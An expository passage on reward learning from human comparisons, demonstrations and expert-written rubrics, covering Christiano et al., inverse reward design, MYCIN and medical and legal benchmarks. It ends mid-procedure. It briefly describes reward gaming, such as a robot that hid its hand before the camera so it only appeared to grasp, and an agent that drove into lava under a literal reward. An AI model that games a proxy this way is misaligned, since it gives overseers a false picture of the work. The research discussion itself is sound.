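In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the agent trained on the current estimate of the reward while a person compared clips of its latest behaviour and the program refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The program mostly selected pairs for which several reward models gave different predictions, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

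The simulated robot's backflip took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. For comparison, OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand. It multiplied the speed of the robot's backward rotation by

1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed

The robot trained on this formula also did a backflip, but in their view it was "a lot less elegant".

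So it was possible to write a reward for a backflip, and the comparisons mainly saved time and improved the style. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and reported no blind judgement of elegance. Elegance is still a good example of a quality that a person can see in a clip but that the researchers' formula had no term for.

Christiano and colleagues also tested tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. But it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

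The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and its rallies went on forever. A learned reward is itself a proxy, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows formally how optimising it can amplify its errors.

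### From robots to language models

The same approach suits writing, where good work is hard to define. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two language models, and asks which is better. A program cannot look up the answer, as it could for a question about who is president. *GPT-2 preference learning* recommends learning a reward from human critics instead of relying on "some nonexistent definition of good poetry".

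In the standard method, people choose between two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to get high scores from the reward model. A comment on OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes collecting the comparisons and maximising a learned score as two almost unrelated ideas. Developers can keep the comparisons and use them in a different way.

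According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), comparisons became the most widely used subjective feedback largely because they are practical to collect in bulk. The survey adds that demonstrations, scores and written critiques can often provide richer information, especially about personal or open-ended tasks. Lambert notes that language model researchers rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, though the two fields are closely related, and attributes this to how engineers arrived at a method that worked reliably.

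Researchers have since returned to demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes a method that alternates between two steps, much like Abbeel and Ng's. A reward model learns to distinguish expert answers from the language model's own, and the language model then learns to produce answers that are harder to distinguish from the expert ones. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward in a similar way but base it on a small set of features of each answer, so that a person can read it. Using this reward to choose among finished answers improved results, as did training a model on it. They also used the method to teach a single model to adapt its answers to different audiences.

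### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as choices

Comparisons and demonstrations seem to require different mathematics, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers both, along with much else. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options C. A function ψ, which they call the grounding, translates each option into behaviour by the robot. The probability that the person chooses option c is

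P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses better options. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she always takes the best.

In a comparison, C contains the two clips, and with β = 1 the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, C contains every route the person could have taken. In a correction, the person pushes the robot while it moves, and C contains every push they could have given. The grounding maps each push to a path in which the rest of the robot's planned motion bends smoothly to fit the push. Switching a robot off is also a choice, between letting it continue as planned and having it stop where it is.

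The program begins with a range of possible rewards and, after each choice the person makes, gives more weight to those that made the choice likely. This lets it combine different kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal can show that the person wants the robot to keep off the rug, but it reveals nothing about the goal. A demonstration also shows that she wants the robot to reach the goal, because she could have chosen a path that didn't.

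If the driver steers the car 30 cm further from the cyclist, she has rejected both smaller and larger corrections. Her choice therefore sets both an upper and a lower limit on how much she values clearance, whereas choosing trip B set only a lower limit.

People also leave evidence of their preferences without meaning to. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which someone must have made the effort to arrange. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* uses a similar example of an intact but dusty vase. Keeping a vase intact takes effort, so its condition suggests that somebody cares about it. The dust isn't evidence of a preference, because it settles on its own. The formula even covers a hand-written reward, which *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats as evidence of what its designer wanted.

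But the designer has to guess which options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. Suppose the driver passes a cyclist at 0.8 m because a parked van leaves no more room. If the designer assumes that she could have left 1.5 m, the program will infer that she cares much less about clearance than she does.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

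One objection to this approach is that behaviour is almost always consistent with more than one reward. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But other differences between rewards matter when the agent goes somewhere new. If the driver demonstrates only on wide roads, a reward for staying away from cyclists and a reward for staying near the centre line may explain her behaviour equally well. On a narrow road with lorries coming the other way, the two rewards would lead to very different driving.

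The remedy is to watch her on narrow roads too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, as can demonstrations by people who discount the future at two different rates. Their result applies to a person who sometimes chooses worse options, but does so less often the worse they are. The designer needs these lapses to estimate w. If everyone always chose trip B, the designer would know only that w is above 1.8, but because 12% chose A, the designer can estimate it at 3.6. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent experts from its guarantees for the same reason.

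Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a problem that more environments cannot solve. They model a person as having a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Suppose the driver always gives cyclists plenty of room. She may plan sensibly and want them to be safe. She may want to frighten them but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing and drive this way out of habit.

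Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. This holds because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Even knowing everything a person would do therefore doesn't narrow down their reward. Without further assumptions, every policy an agent could follow has a loss of at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

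Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. In any reasonable programming language, reversing both takes only a few more characters, so the driver who wants to frighten cyclists and always fails is about as simple as the one who wants them safe. The driver who wants nothing may be simpler still, because a short program can construct her from the behaviour alone. A realistic account would have to describe human biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argued that such an account is unlikely to be among the simplest, but left this as a conjecture.

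They concluded that an observer needs "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People evidently have such assumptions, since they regularly judge each other's wishes and errors and often agree.

The result is less of a problem in practice than it may seem, because the Bradley-Terry formula already assumes that people usually choose what they value more. That assumption rules out the driver who wants to frighten cyclists, but it also means that any consistent mistake in people's choices counts as something they want. How well a learned reward reflects their preferences therefore depends on how accurate the assumption is.

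### What the designer still specifies

Skalse and Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the standard models of human behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications. They add in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the relation between people's preferences and behaviour is too complex for a simple model to capture fully.

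How much this matters depends on the kind of error. In the driving example, allowing for one random answer in ten, as Christiano and colleagues do, raises the estimated value of a metre from 3.6 minutes to only about 3.8, if the designer also applies the allowance to the choices about minutes. A consistent error is worse. Suppose a wide-angle camera makes the 1.1 m difference between the trips look like 0.6 m. People who value a metre at 3.6 minutes will then choose trip B only about 55% of the time, and the program will estimate the value of a metre at 2 minutes. More comparisons would only reduce the uncertainty around this wrong estimate.

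An OpenAI robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

The usual formula can also be wrong about what people are judging. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Adding up the rewards within each clip favours the first because it shows no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

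Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. In a driving game on a grid, this predicted people's choices better than the usual formula did, and the resulting policies tended to match people's preferences better. They also proved that, with unlimited comparisons from people who judge this way, a program can recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. The usual formula doesn't guarantee this in several cases, for example when people never make mistakes. However, the regret formula assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely if they don't know the task well.

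Recent theory gives reasons for both confidence and caution. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that a reward learned from an expert who is slightly mistaken about her goal transfers about as well as the expert herself performs. But *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that any departure from the Bradley-Terry formula increases the number of comparisons needed to rank n answers from a multiple of n log n to roughly a multiple of n². For 1,000 answers, this is an increase from about 7,000 to a million, before the other terms in the formulas.

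People who are still learning what they like are harder to model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. If an observer assumes only that her choices improve until they are, on average, almost as good as always choosing the best option, the observer can learn which option is best for her, but not how much better it is than the others. To learn how much better, the observer needs a more specific assumption about how she chooses.

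Skalse and Abate mention that researchers can improve a model of human behaviour by adding known biases by hand or by learning the model from data. The first method still requires the designer to specify something by hand. The second is limited by Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a program can't separate mistakes from preferences without assuming something about one or the other.

Designers may also choose the features. Abbeel and Ng's simulated driver had 15 of them, covering the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. None concerned cyclists, so no demonstration could have taught the program to give them room. Abbeel and Ng proved that the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the part of the reward that the features cannot express, but this bound allows a large shortfall if that part is large. Designers still choose features. *Preference-Based Reward Learning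 under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes rewards that are weighted sums of given features as standard in the theory of learning from comparisons, and Wiliński and colleagues chose a small set of features partly so that people could interpret the reward.

A neural network can learn a reward from raw observations without a list of features, but it can learn only from what people notice. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for straining the joints from their robotics tasks because a person watching a clip can't see the strain. A robot's owner who cares about motor wear would have to measure it or say that it matters.

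Even the contractors' comparisons relied partly on written criteria. They received a description of one or two sentences before judging each task. For a four-legged robot called Ant, their instructions were to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". Their comparisons trained the robot considerably better than the same number of simulated comparisons based on the task's true reward. That reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful than giving people the instruction.

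## The reply that trained experts can state their criteria

The main reply to the argument from tacit preferences is that trained experts can often state what a layperson can only recognise. The people who struggled to state their preferences in the examples so far were mostly amateurs. Abbeel and Ng were computer scientists and ordinary drivers, and the owner of the table has never had to explain tidiness to anyone. A driving instructor, by contrast, has to explain mistakes to pupils several times a day, such as passing a cyclist too closely.

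Much of professional training is learning words for differences. A novice calls a wine harsh, while a trained taster can say whether acid, tannin or alcohol makes it so. The clinicians who wrote the scoring criteria for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used "suggestive of", "highly suspicious for" and "diagnostic of" to distinguish how strongly a finding indicates a disease, though a patient might think the phrases all mean the same thing.

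Experts also have to defend their judgements. A doctor justifies a treatment to colleagues, a judge writes an opinion that a higher court may overturn, and a football referee has to name the offence. If the reasons don't fit the decision, somebody is likely to object. Experts therefore get a lot of practice stating standards that other people can apply, and writing a reward requires such standards.

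The reply can be right even if some skills can't be put into words. A surgeon may be unable to say how tightly to pull a stitch, yet know exactly what a patient must hear before agreeing to the operation. The reply also doesn't require experts to give numerical weights. The gravitational-wave specialists whom Collins consulted could say what put them off the professor's paper, but not how much self-citation is too much. And the reasons experts give may not be the ones that move them, a possibility psychologists have tested separately. A stated criterion is still useful in a reward if it picks out good work, even when the expert reached the verdict in some other way.

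### MYCIN and the knowledge engineers

Programmers tried to build on experts' stated knowledge long before language models. MYCIN, an expert system that a Stanford group developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, an account by its developers, a "knowledge engineer" learned enough of the specialists' vocabulary to ask sensible questions and turned the answers into if-then rules. Under one rule, an organism from a patient's blood was probably a bacteroides if it was rod-shaped, gram-negative (which a staining test reveals) and anaerobic, and had probably entered through the gut. The program prompted for the certainty of this conclusion on a scale of 1 to 10, and the answer was 9.

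After adding a rule, the engineer reran old cases to check that MYCIN still handled them properly. The expert then tried new cases until something went wrong, and the two of them revised the rules and started again.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with human doctors. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the organism. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

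The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN only narrowly beat the best specialist, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80 to the specialist's 50. But it clearly performed at about the specialists' level, and it never failed to cover a treatable organism, whereas two of the five specialists each failed once.

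Ten cases is a small sample, and the developers drew the rules from published case series and hundreds of hospital records as well as from what experts said. The judges also disagreed a good deal, though all of them could say what they would prescribe. They rejected about a third of even the most acceptable set of prescriptions. For one patient, four judges would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four rejected that choice and wanted to add a second drug.

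Getting the rules out of experts was slow. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN group's retrospective, calls this step the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore describe the same problem with two later systems that used MYCIN's framework, one of them for structural engineers. Experts' first attempts at rules were often too general, and they found it easier to correct a rule when they saw it go wrong on a particular patient. The MYCIN group tried to rely less on knowledge engineers but largely failed.

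The infectious disease experts had particular trouble giving numbers. In principle, each rule needed separate figures for how likely a conclusion was and how much it mattered, but the experts were unwilling or unable to be so precise, so the group settled for one rough number per rule. It later found that experts needed only four or five degrees of strength, and that changing a 0.7 to a 0.8 made little difference, partly because several rules usually contributed to each conclusion.

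The developers retired MYCIN's infectious disease rules in 1978 without ever trying the program on hospital wards. MYCIN required typed answers to 50 or 60 questions per patient, and few doctors wanted to do that when they could phone a specialist. The quality of the rules had little to do with the program's retirement or the lack of a ward trial.

So experts could state much of what they knew when they had patient help and real cases to correct themselves on. But their problem suited the method, which *Major Lessons from This Work* recommends for narrow problems that have a limited vocabulary and take experts time to reason through. Judging the elegance of a backflip is different, because it takes only a second or two and the vocabulary for elegance is not limited.

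### From rules to sentences

MYCIN could use a fact only if someone had defined a field for it. When the engineer typed that an organism was a gram-negative rod, the program split this into one entry for the stain and another for the shape. Knowledge engineers spent much of their effort translating what experts said into this kind of format. A language model can read the expert's own sentence, so a criterion no longer has to be written as a formula.

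For the cyclist, the designer had to add a weight for distance, then a cap, then exceptions for traffic jams and rain. With a judge model that can watch a recording of the trip, she can instead write that the car should give the cyclist comfortable room for the speed, the road and the weather, even though she still can't say how many metres that is.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria. Each is in ordinary language and separate enough for different people to check it independently and reach the same answer. In the simplest kind of rubric, every criterion has a yes-or-no answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn these answers into a reward with a weighted average:

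reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge model marks the answer as meeting it and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns 2 points for avoiding a fault that would otherwise have a weight of −2.

Suppose the designer writes three criteria for a car trip. Trip A, as before, saves 6 minutes and passes the cyclist at 0.4 m, while trip B saves 4 minutes and passes at 1.5 m.

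| Criterion | Weight | Trip A | Trip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the cyclist comfortable room for the speed, road and weather | 5 | No | Yes |
| Saves at least five minutes | 3 | Yes | No |
| Brakes hard without need | −2 | No | No |

Trip B scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, and trip A scores (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. B wins whenever the cyclist's room has more weight than the five minutes, so here the designer only needs to know which matters more. With a dozen criteria, the sizes of the weights would matter more often.

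This rubric could also give 0.7 to a car that stays parked, since a parked car never crowds the cyclist or brakes hard. The designer forgot to require the car to reach its destination. Putting criteria into words makes them easier to write, but a designer can still leave one out.

Small choices in the formula also change the scores. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) subtracts points for faults in an answer and divides by the positive weights alone, which gives trip B 5/8 (0.625) and trip A 3/8 (0.375). It also offers a version that accounts for the lowest possible score. Under that version, B gets 0.7 whether the designer writes "brakes hard" as a fault or "avoids braking hard" as a merit.

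Gunjal and colleagues gave each criterion a label (essential, important, optional or pitfall) instead of a numerical weight. They then gave the judge model the whole list and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. In training, this worked somewhat better overall than a fixed sum. It suits experts who can rank their criteria but can't assign them numerical weights, although nobody can see exactly how the judge weighed one criterion against another.

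### Criteria from physicians, lawyers and financiers

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a large collection of criteria written by experts. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians in 60 countries. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion sets out one expectation, such as a correct fact or advice to seek urgent care, and is worth between −10 and +10 points.

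Most of the criteria apply to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written answers to 3,474 of the benchmark's questions. About 85% of the criteria it applied were written for one particular conversation, and the rest came from a short list that physicians had agreed on for many conversations. Roughly 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid. Each answer was graded on 2 to 48 criteria, with a median of 12.

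To check whether a judge model could apply such criteria, physicians graded 29,511 responses against the 34 criteria on the shared list, producing 60,896 grades. The measure of agreement, macro-F1, averages one score for "met" and another for "not met", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. Perfect agreement scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 at best. HealthBench's developers reported 0.709 for the judge model GPT-4.1, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reported almost the same result on a sample of 3,000 responses.

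A score of about 0.7 is close to the level at which physicians agree with each other. On a small part of the same data, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports agreement of 0.728 between physicians and 0.667 to 0.674 between physicians and judge models, so the judge models were only slightly worse than a second physician. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared 82,500 decisions by two groups of physicians in a Chinese benchmark and found an average agreement of 0.772. But a criterion that two physicians apply differently isn't fully explicit, even for experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) points out that 94.1% of cases in HealthBench had exactly two graders, so it is hard to work out who was right when they disagreed.

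PRBench applies the same approach to law and finance. Its 182 contributors wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, 10 to 30 for each task. The lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience. One finance task is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without having to sell any. An answer gets 10 points for giving the correct formula for the liquidity ratio, and 7 for recommending borrowing facilities that the bank has arranged in advance.

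Akyürek and colleagues told contributors to cover every aspect of a perfect answer, to test one thing per criterion, and to include everything a grader would need to know. For each criterion, contributors first chose one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a number within that level. If they considered a criterion important but not critical, for instance, they chose a number between 4 and 7. MYCIN's experts had also needed about six levels.

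A second expert reviewed each task and suggested changes. Independent experts then checked whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well made, and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. On 101 tasks, two experts graded the same answers, and comparing their grades gave a macro-F1 of 0.813. The best judge models reached about 0.80 when compared with the experts. Lawyers and financiers can evidently write criteria that their colleagues accept and can apply fairly consistently.

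Writing criteria takes experts a long time, as it did for MYCIN. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting for *ProfBench*. They spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, writing the question and the criteria, justifying every criterion, and marking three answers. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria. When two more experts in the same field marked a sample of 1,127 answers, each against a single criterion, agreement was excellent, with a kappa of 0.912 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

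These figures are impressive, but they don't measure what the experts left out. PRBench's 93.9% concerns criteria that had already been written, and it is easier to approve a criterion than to notice that one is missing. The rules may also filter out tacit judgments, since PRBench's contributors had to write criteria that most readers would apply in the same way. A lawyer who feels that an argument is thin, but can't turn this into a yes-or-no question, will probably leave it out. Only 3% of ProfBench's criteria concern style, and one of them is "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use", which names a quality without describing it, much as Spangher and colleagues' annotators did.

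The contributors were not typical professionals either. Everyone who contributed to PRBench and ProfBench had passed tests before starting, and *Xpertbench* (2026), which covers several professions, dropped experts whose work was inconsistent. These projects show what experts who are good at writing criteria can do, though a company designing a reward could select its experts in the same way.

Another difficulty is that most of these criteria are specific to one question. A physician who lists what a good answer to a particular worried parent must contain hasn't stated what makes medical advice good in general, which limits the claim that experts can state their standards. A reward can work without a general statement if each training task has its own rubric. When Gunjal and colleagues instead used one generic list for every question, it worked less well because it missed what particular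 questions required. But giving each task its own rubric means writing thousands of them, and they had language models do this for their training data, working from reference answers.

### Correcting a reward, and the cost of long tasks

Written criteria are easier to correct than a reward model learned from comparisons, even where experts' knowledge is incomplete. When a rubric rewards the wrong thing, someone can read it, find the faulty line and change it. In the parked car example, the fix is to add one criterion. If a learned reward model has the same fault, the designer must detect it from the model's scores and then collect new comparisons to correct it. Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to pick up superficial features like length and formatting.

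A rubric can also show where an agent falls short. PRBench groups criteria by the ability they test. In one group, on international tax law, GPT-5 met 64% of the criteria and Grok-4 met 16%. A single learned score would not show which part of the answer lost points. Similarly, doctors using MYCIN in the 1970s could type "why" to see the rule behind a question it asked.

Comparisons take longer when the work is long. The 900 backflip comparisons were quick only because the clips were short. Suppose an agent spends a day preparing a company's tax return, and an accountant needs half an hour to follow what it did. At two runs per comparison, 900 comparisons would take her 900 hours. She could instead spend 20 hours writing a rubric, which a judge model could then apply to every later attempt. Judging is comparatively cheap. Wang and colleagues could run their whole benchmark for $12 with one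 of OpenAI's models.

Rubrics save less time when tasks vary. ProfBench has only 80 tasks, which took 800 to 1,600 hours in total at 10 to 20 hours each. A reward model trained on comparisons can be applied to tasks outside its training data, though its scores may be inaccurate. Rubrics are therefore most attractive when an agent attempts the same task many times, or when one set of criteria suits many similar tasks.

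### How much the judge model contributes

Critics can object that the written words are only part of the reward. A judge model can apply the phrase "comfortable room for the speed, the road and the weather" only because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing how people drive and what frightens them. On this view, the designer has only indicated her preference, and the judge model has supplied the tacit part.

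This reply has some merit, but even experts' stated criteria need interpretation. The grading instructions in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) have to explain that when a criterion lists examples after "such as", an answer need not include all of them, which most physicians would understand without being told. Designers can add a sentence whenever they find a misreading like this, but as Polanyi observed, the reader always has to work out some of the meaning.

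A reward can still work if the judge model has to fill gaps in the written criteria, just as courts can apply laws that require "reasonable care" without defining it for every case. The criteria and the judge model together must give high scores to the right work, and the criteria must contribute to that result. Researchers can test their contribution by changing the criteria and keeping the judge the same.

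Gunjal and colleagues did so with about 3,000 HealthBench questions. For each question, they paired an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately altered version, and had judge models of several sizes score both. Every model picked the approved answer more often when it had a rubric for the question, and the smallest models improved most. The rubrics would have made no difference if the judges had already had all the necessary understanding. The test may somewhat overstate how much rubrics help, because deliberate alterations are probably easier to catch with a checklist than the differences between two honest attempts.

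Psychotherapy is a harder case. *Artificial Authority* describes a study by Li and colleagues in which language models rated the relationship between counsellors and clients in 859 online sessions. Detailed written guidelines raised the average correlation with human ratings by 23.61%. GPT-4's correlation rose by 76% on the item that asked how far the counsellor and client liked each other, which is a highly tacit judgement. Even so, the best combination of model and instructions reached an overall correlation of only about 0.50 with the human experts, leaving much of their judgement unexplained.

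Agreement with experts also depends on which model is the judge. Given the same PRBench criteria, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the experts noticeably less than GPT-4.1 did. In *JHealthBench-L*, every judge model tested was stricter than the physicians. Agreement can be much higher, as in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), where a judge model and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.37% of 3,864 items. But raw agreement can be high simply because most answers meet most criteria, and all the answers in this study came from a single model.

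A designer can't tell from a rubric's wording how a particular judge model will apply it. She needs to compare the model's verdicts with a sample of the experts' own, even if the experts wrote every criterion.

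## Combining written criteria with examples

A designer can combine written and learned rewards by writing down the criteria she can state and using people's choices to correct them. On this view, the written reward is evidence of what she wants, like a demonstration or a comparison, and an agent shouldn't take it literally.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in 2017. In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that has to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to meet dirt paths and lawns, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. Then the robot comes to some lava. Because Alice never thought of lava, her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives in.

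Her reward was fine for the places she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that this holds for designers in general: the better a reward works in the situations a designer considered, the more likely she is to write it. Let w be the weights of what she really wants and v the weights she wrote. Then

P(v | w) = exp(β · w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Here φ(v) lists how much of each feature the robot accumulates in those situations when it pursues v, so w·φ(v) is the value of its behaviour by her real standards. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over every reward she could have written. The robot starts with a range of possible w and uses Bayes' rule to favour those that make Alice's v likely.

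Her tests contained no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way whether w gave lava a negative, zero or positive weight. All these values stay as probable as before. The range of probable weights for grass narrows, because a different weight on grass would have changed the robot's route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot take a sample of the rewards that remain possible and plan for the worst one at each step, since averaging over them would discard this uncertainty. In simple simulated grids, this reliably kept the robot out of the lava, even when it had no category for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. The robot did worse when Alice's reward relied on a program that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. It then had to find a reward based on the raw numbers that would explain behaviour planned from the sorted cells, and work out how uncertain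 that reward was.

The method also helped when a proxy stopped working. Two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in the training map but different readings for some cells later. Alice's reward used one sensor, but a reward using the other would have done just as well in her tests, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

A robot that plans for the worst will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots would have to go back to the designer with questions. They also assumed the designer's mistakes are random, and left systematic mistakes to later work.

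How the method handles a tacit preference depends on what the robot assumes the designer could have written. In the driving example, the reward counts minutes saved and hard braking. If the designer's test drives had no cyclists in them, the robot remains uncertain about the value of a metre of clearance, as it did about the penalty for lava. But suppose there were cyclists, and she kept the reward after the car took trip A and passed them at 0.4 m. If she could have written a reward that led to trip B, her choice is evidence that she doesn't care about clearance. With β = 1, the odds that she values clearance at zero rather than at 3.6 minutes a metre rise about sevenfold. If every reward she could have written led to trip A, her choice is no evidence about clearance.

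*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward as one that the designer "knows implicitly". Such a designer may well have been unable to write a better reward than the one she gave, and an agent that assumes she could have will wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about what she left out.

### Finding the weights

Inverse reward design can show where a written reward is uninformative, but somebody still has to supply what is missing. If only the weights are missing, a few well-chosen comparisons may do. This is the idea of metric elicitation, which Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, illustrate with a doctor who uses a program to detect cancer. The program estimates each patient's risk and flags everyone above a threshold. A low threshold catches more cancers and alarms more healthy people.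 The doctor judges programs by

score = a · (healthy patients cleared) + (1 − a) · (cancers caught)

but she can't say what a is. Her favourite threshold gives it away. Flagging a patient whose risk is p adds (1 − a)p to the expected score, and clearing the same patient adds a(1 − p). The two are equal when p = a, so the best threshold is a itself.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried this out with people:

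1. Start with all thresholds from 0 to 1.
2. Take five evenly spaced thresholds and show the person the results of each neighbouring pair, as numbers of patients out of 100. She picks the better result.
3. Keep the half of the range around the threshold she likes best.
4. Repeat until the range is narrower than 0.05, and use its midpoint as a.

Five rounds of four comparisons each, or 20 in total, are enough. Hiranandani and colleagues had proved that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and that no method can do fundamentally better. However, the experts in their own tests were simulated.

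Ali and colleagues' ten participants were graduates, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare. Their weights made a missed cancer between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm. Each participant then made 15 more choices without knowing that the search had finished. The fitted score predicted at least 87% of these choices for nine participants and 73% for the tenth. In later interviews, all ten said that missing a cancer was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse, even though their choices showed this fairly consistently.

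The study had no baseline, as Ali and colleagues point out. People who mainly want to catch cancers will give the same answers to many randomly chosen pairs. A more telling test would check whether a participant's own weights predict her choices better than another participant's weights do.

Choices can also show that no weights will work. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) takes between one and eight comparisons from each of 80 raters and keeps every set of weights consistent with them. Sometimes there are none. Suppose the driver prefers trip B on an ordinary street, so w must be above 1.8. In a traffic jam, she would rather save six minutes and pass the cyclist at 0.4 m than save five and pass at 1.5 m, so w must be below about 0.9. No w satisfies both, so either she made a mistake or the reward needs a term for speed. The paper also tests weights that do fit on 4,847 further records,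 and concludes that they still need a separate check against the judgements they are supposed to predict.

### Finding the criteria

Weights are useful only if the list of criteria is roughly right. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria while a language model is training, in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. One of their prompts asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and its rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful, and the other adds an irrelevant remark about acids. This difference is obvious when the answers are side by side, but the rubric doesn't capture it.

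For every prompt in each round of training, the procedure is as follows:

1. The current model writes eight answers, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the original model or the model from the previous round.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into new criteria with weights, each based on something in one of the answers.
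3. It merges criteria that overlap, which leaves about eight.
4. A judge model scores the current model's answers on the old and new criteria together, and training pushes that score up.

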